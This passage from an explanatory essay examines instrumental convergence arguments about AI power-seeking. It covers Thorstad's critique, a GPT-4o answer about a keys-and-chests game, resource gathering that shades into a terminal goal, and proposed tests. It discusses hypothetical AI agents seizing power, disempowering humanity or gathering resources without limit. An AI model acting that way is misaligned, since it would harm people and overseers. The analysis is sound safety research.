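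Thorstad accepts that power would help with many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. To support fears of a catastrophe, the argument would have to show that many AI agents would seek power even if doing so would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad finds that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems show this.

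He also doubts that capable systems will repeat the mistake with the keys. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would collect keys and ignore the chests, it answered that this would defeat the purpose of the game. This is weak evidence, because a system can describe the right goal without pursuing it. But his main point still holds, because the theorems describe what would serve an agent's goals and don't determine what those goals are.

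Convergence can occur without any subgoal becoming an end. An agent that wants resources only as a means should stop gathering them when more would no longer help, just as the traveller needs only one ticket. But an agent that keeps trying to make success slightly more certain might never reach that point, and from outside it could look just like an agent that wanted resources for their own sake.

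### Concepts and construction

Some of these disagreements are mainly about concepts. Ngo and Yudkowsky could agree on every fact about the lawyer and still disagree about whether caring for the law has become a terminal goal. Wentworth and Lorell treat the constraints as part of the subgoal, but a critic could treat them as part of the surrounding plan and still expect the chef to act the same way.

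How often agents come to pursue subgoals for their own sake depends on how the particular agents develop. Researchers can test for this by making the means plentiful or removing the end, then observing what the agent does. Whether an AI system would respect the plans of people who don't share its ends also depends on how its developers build it. Wentworth and Lorell propose training a system alongside many copies of itself on shared tasks. That would test whether it learns to cooperate, but copies working on a shared task have the same end, as the chefs do, so the developers would also need to put the system among agents with different ends.
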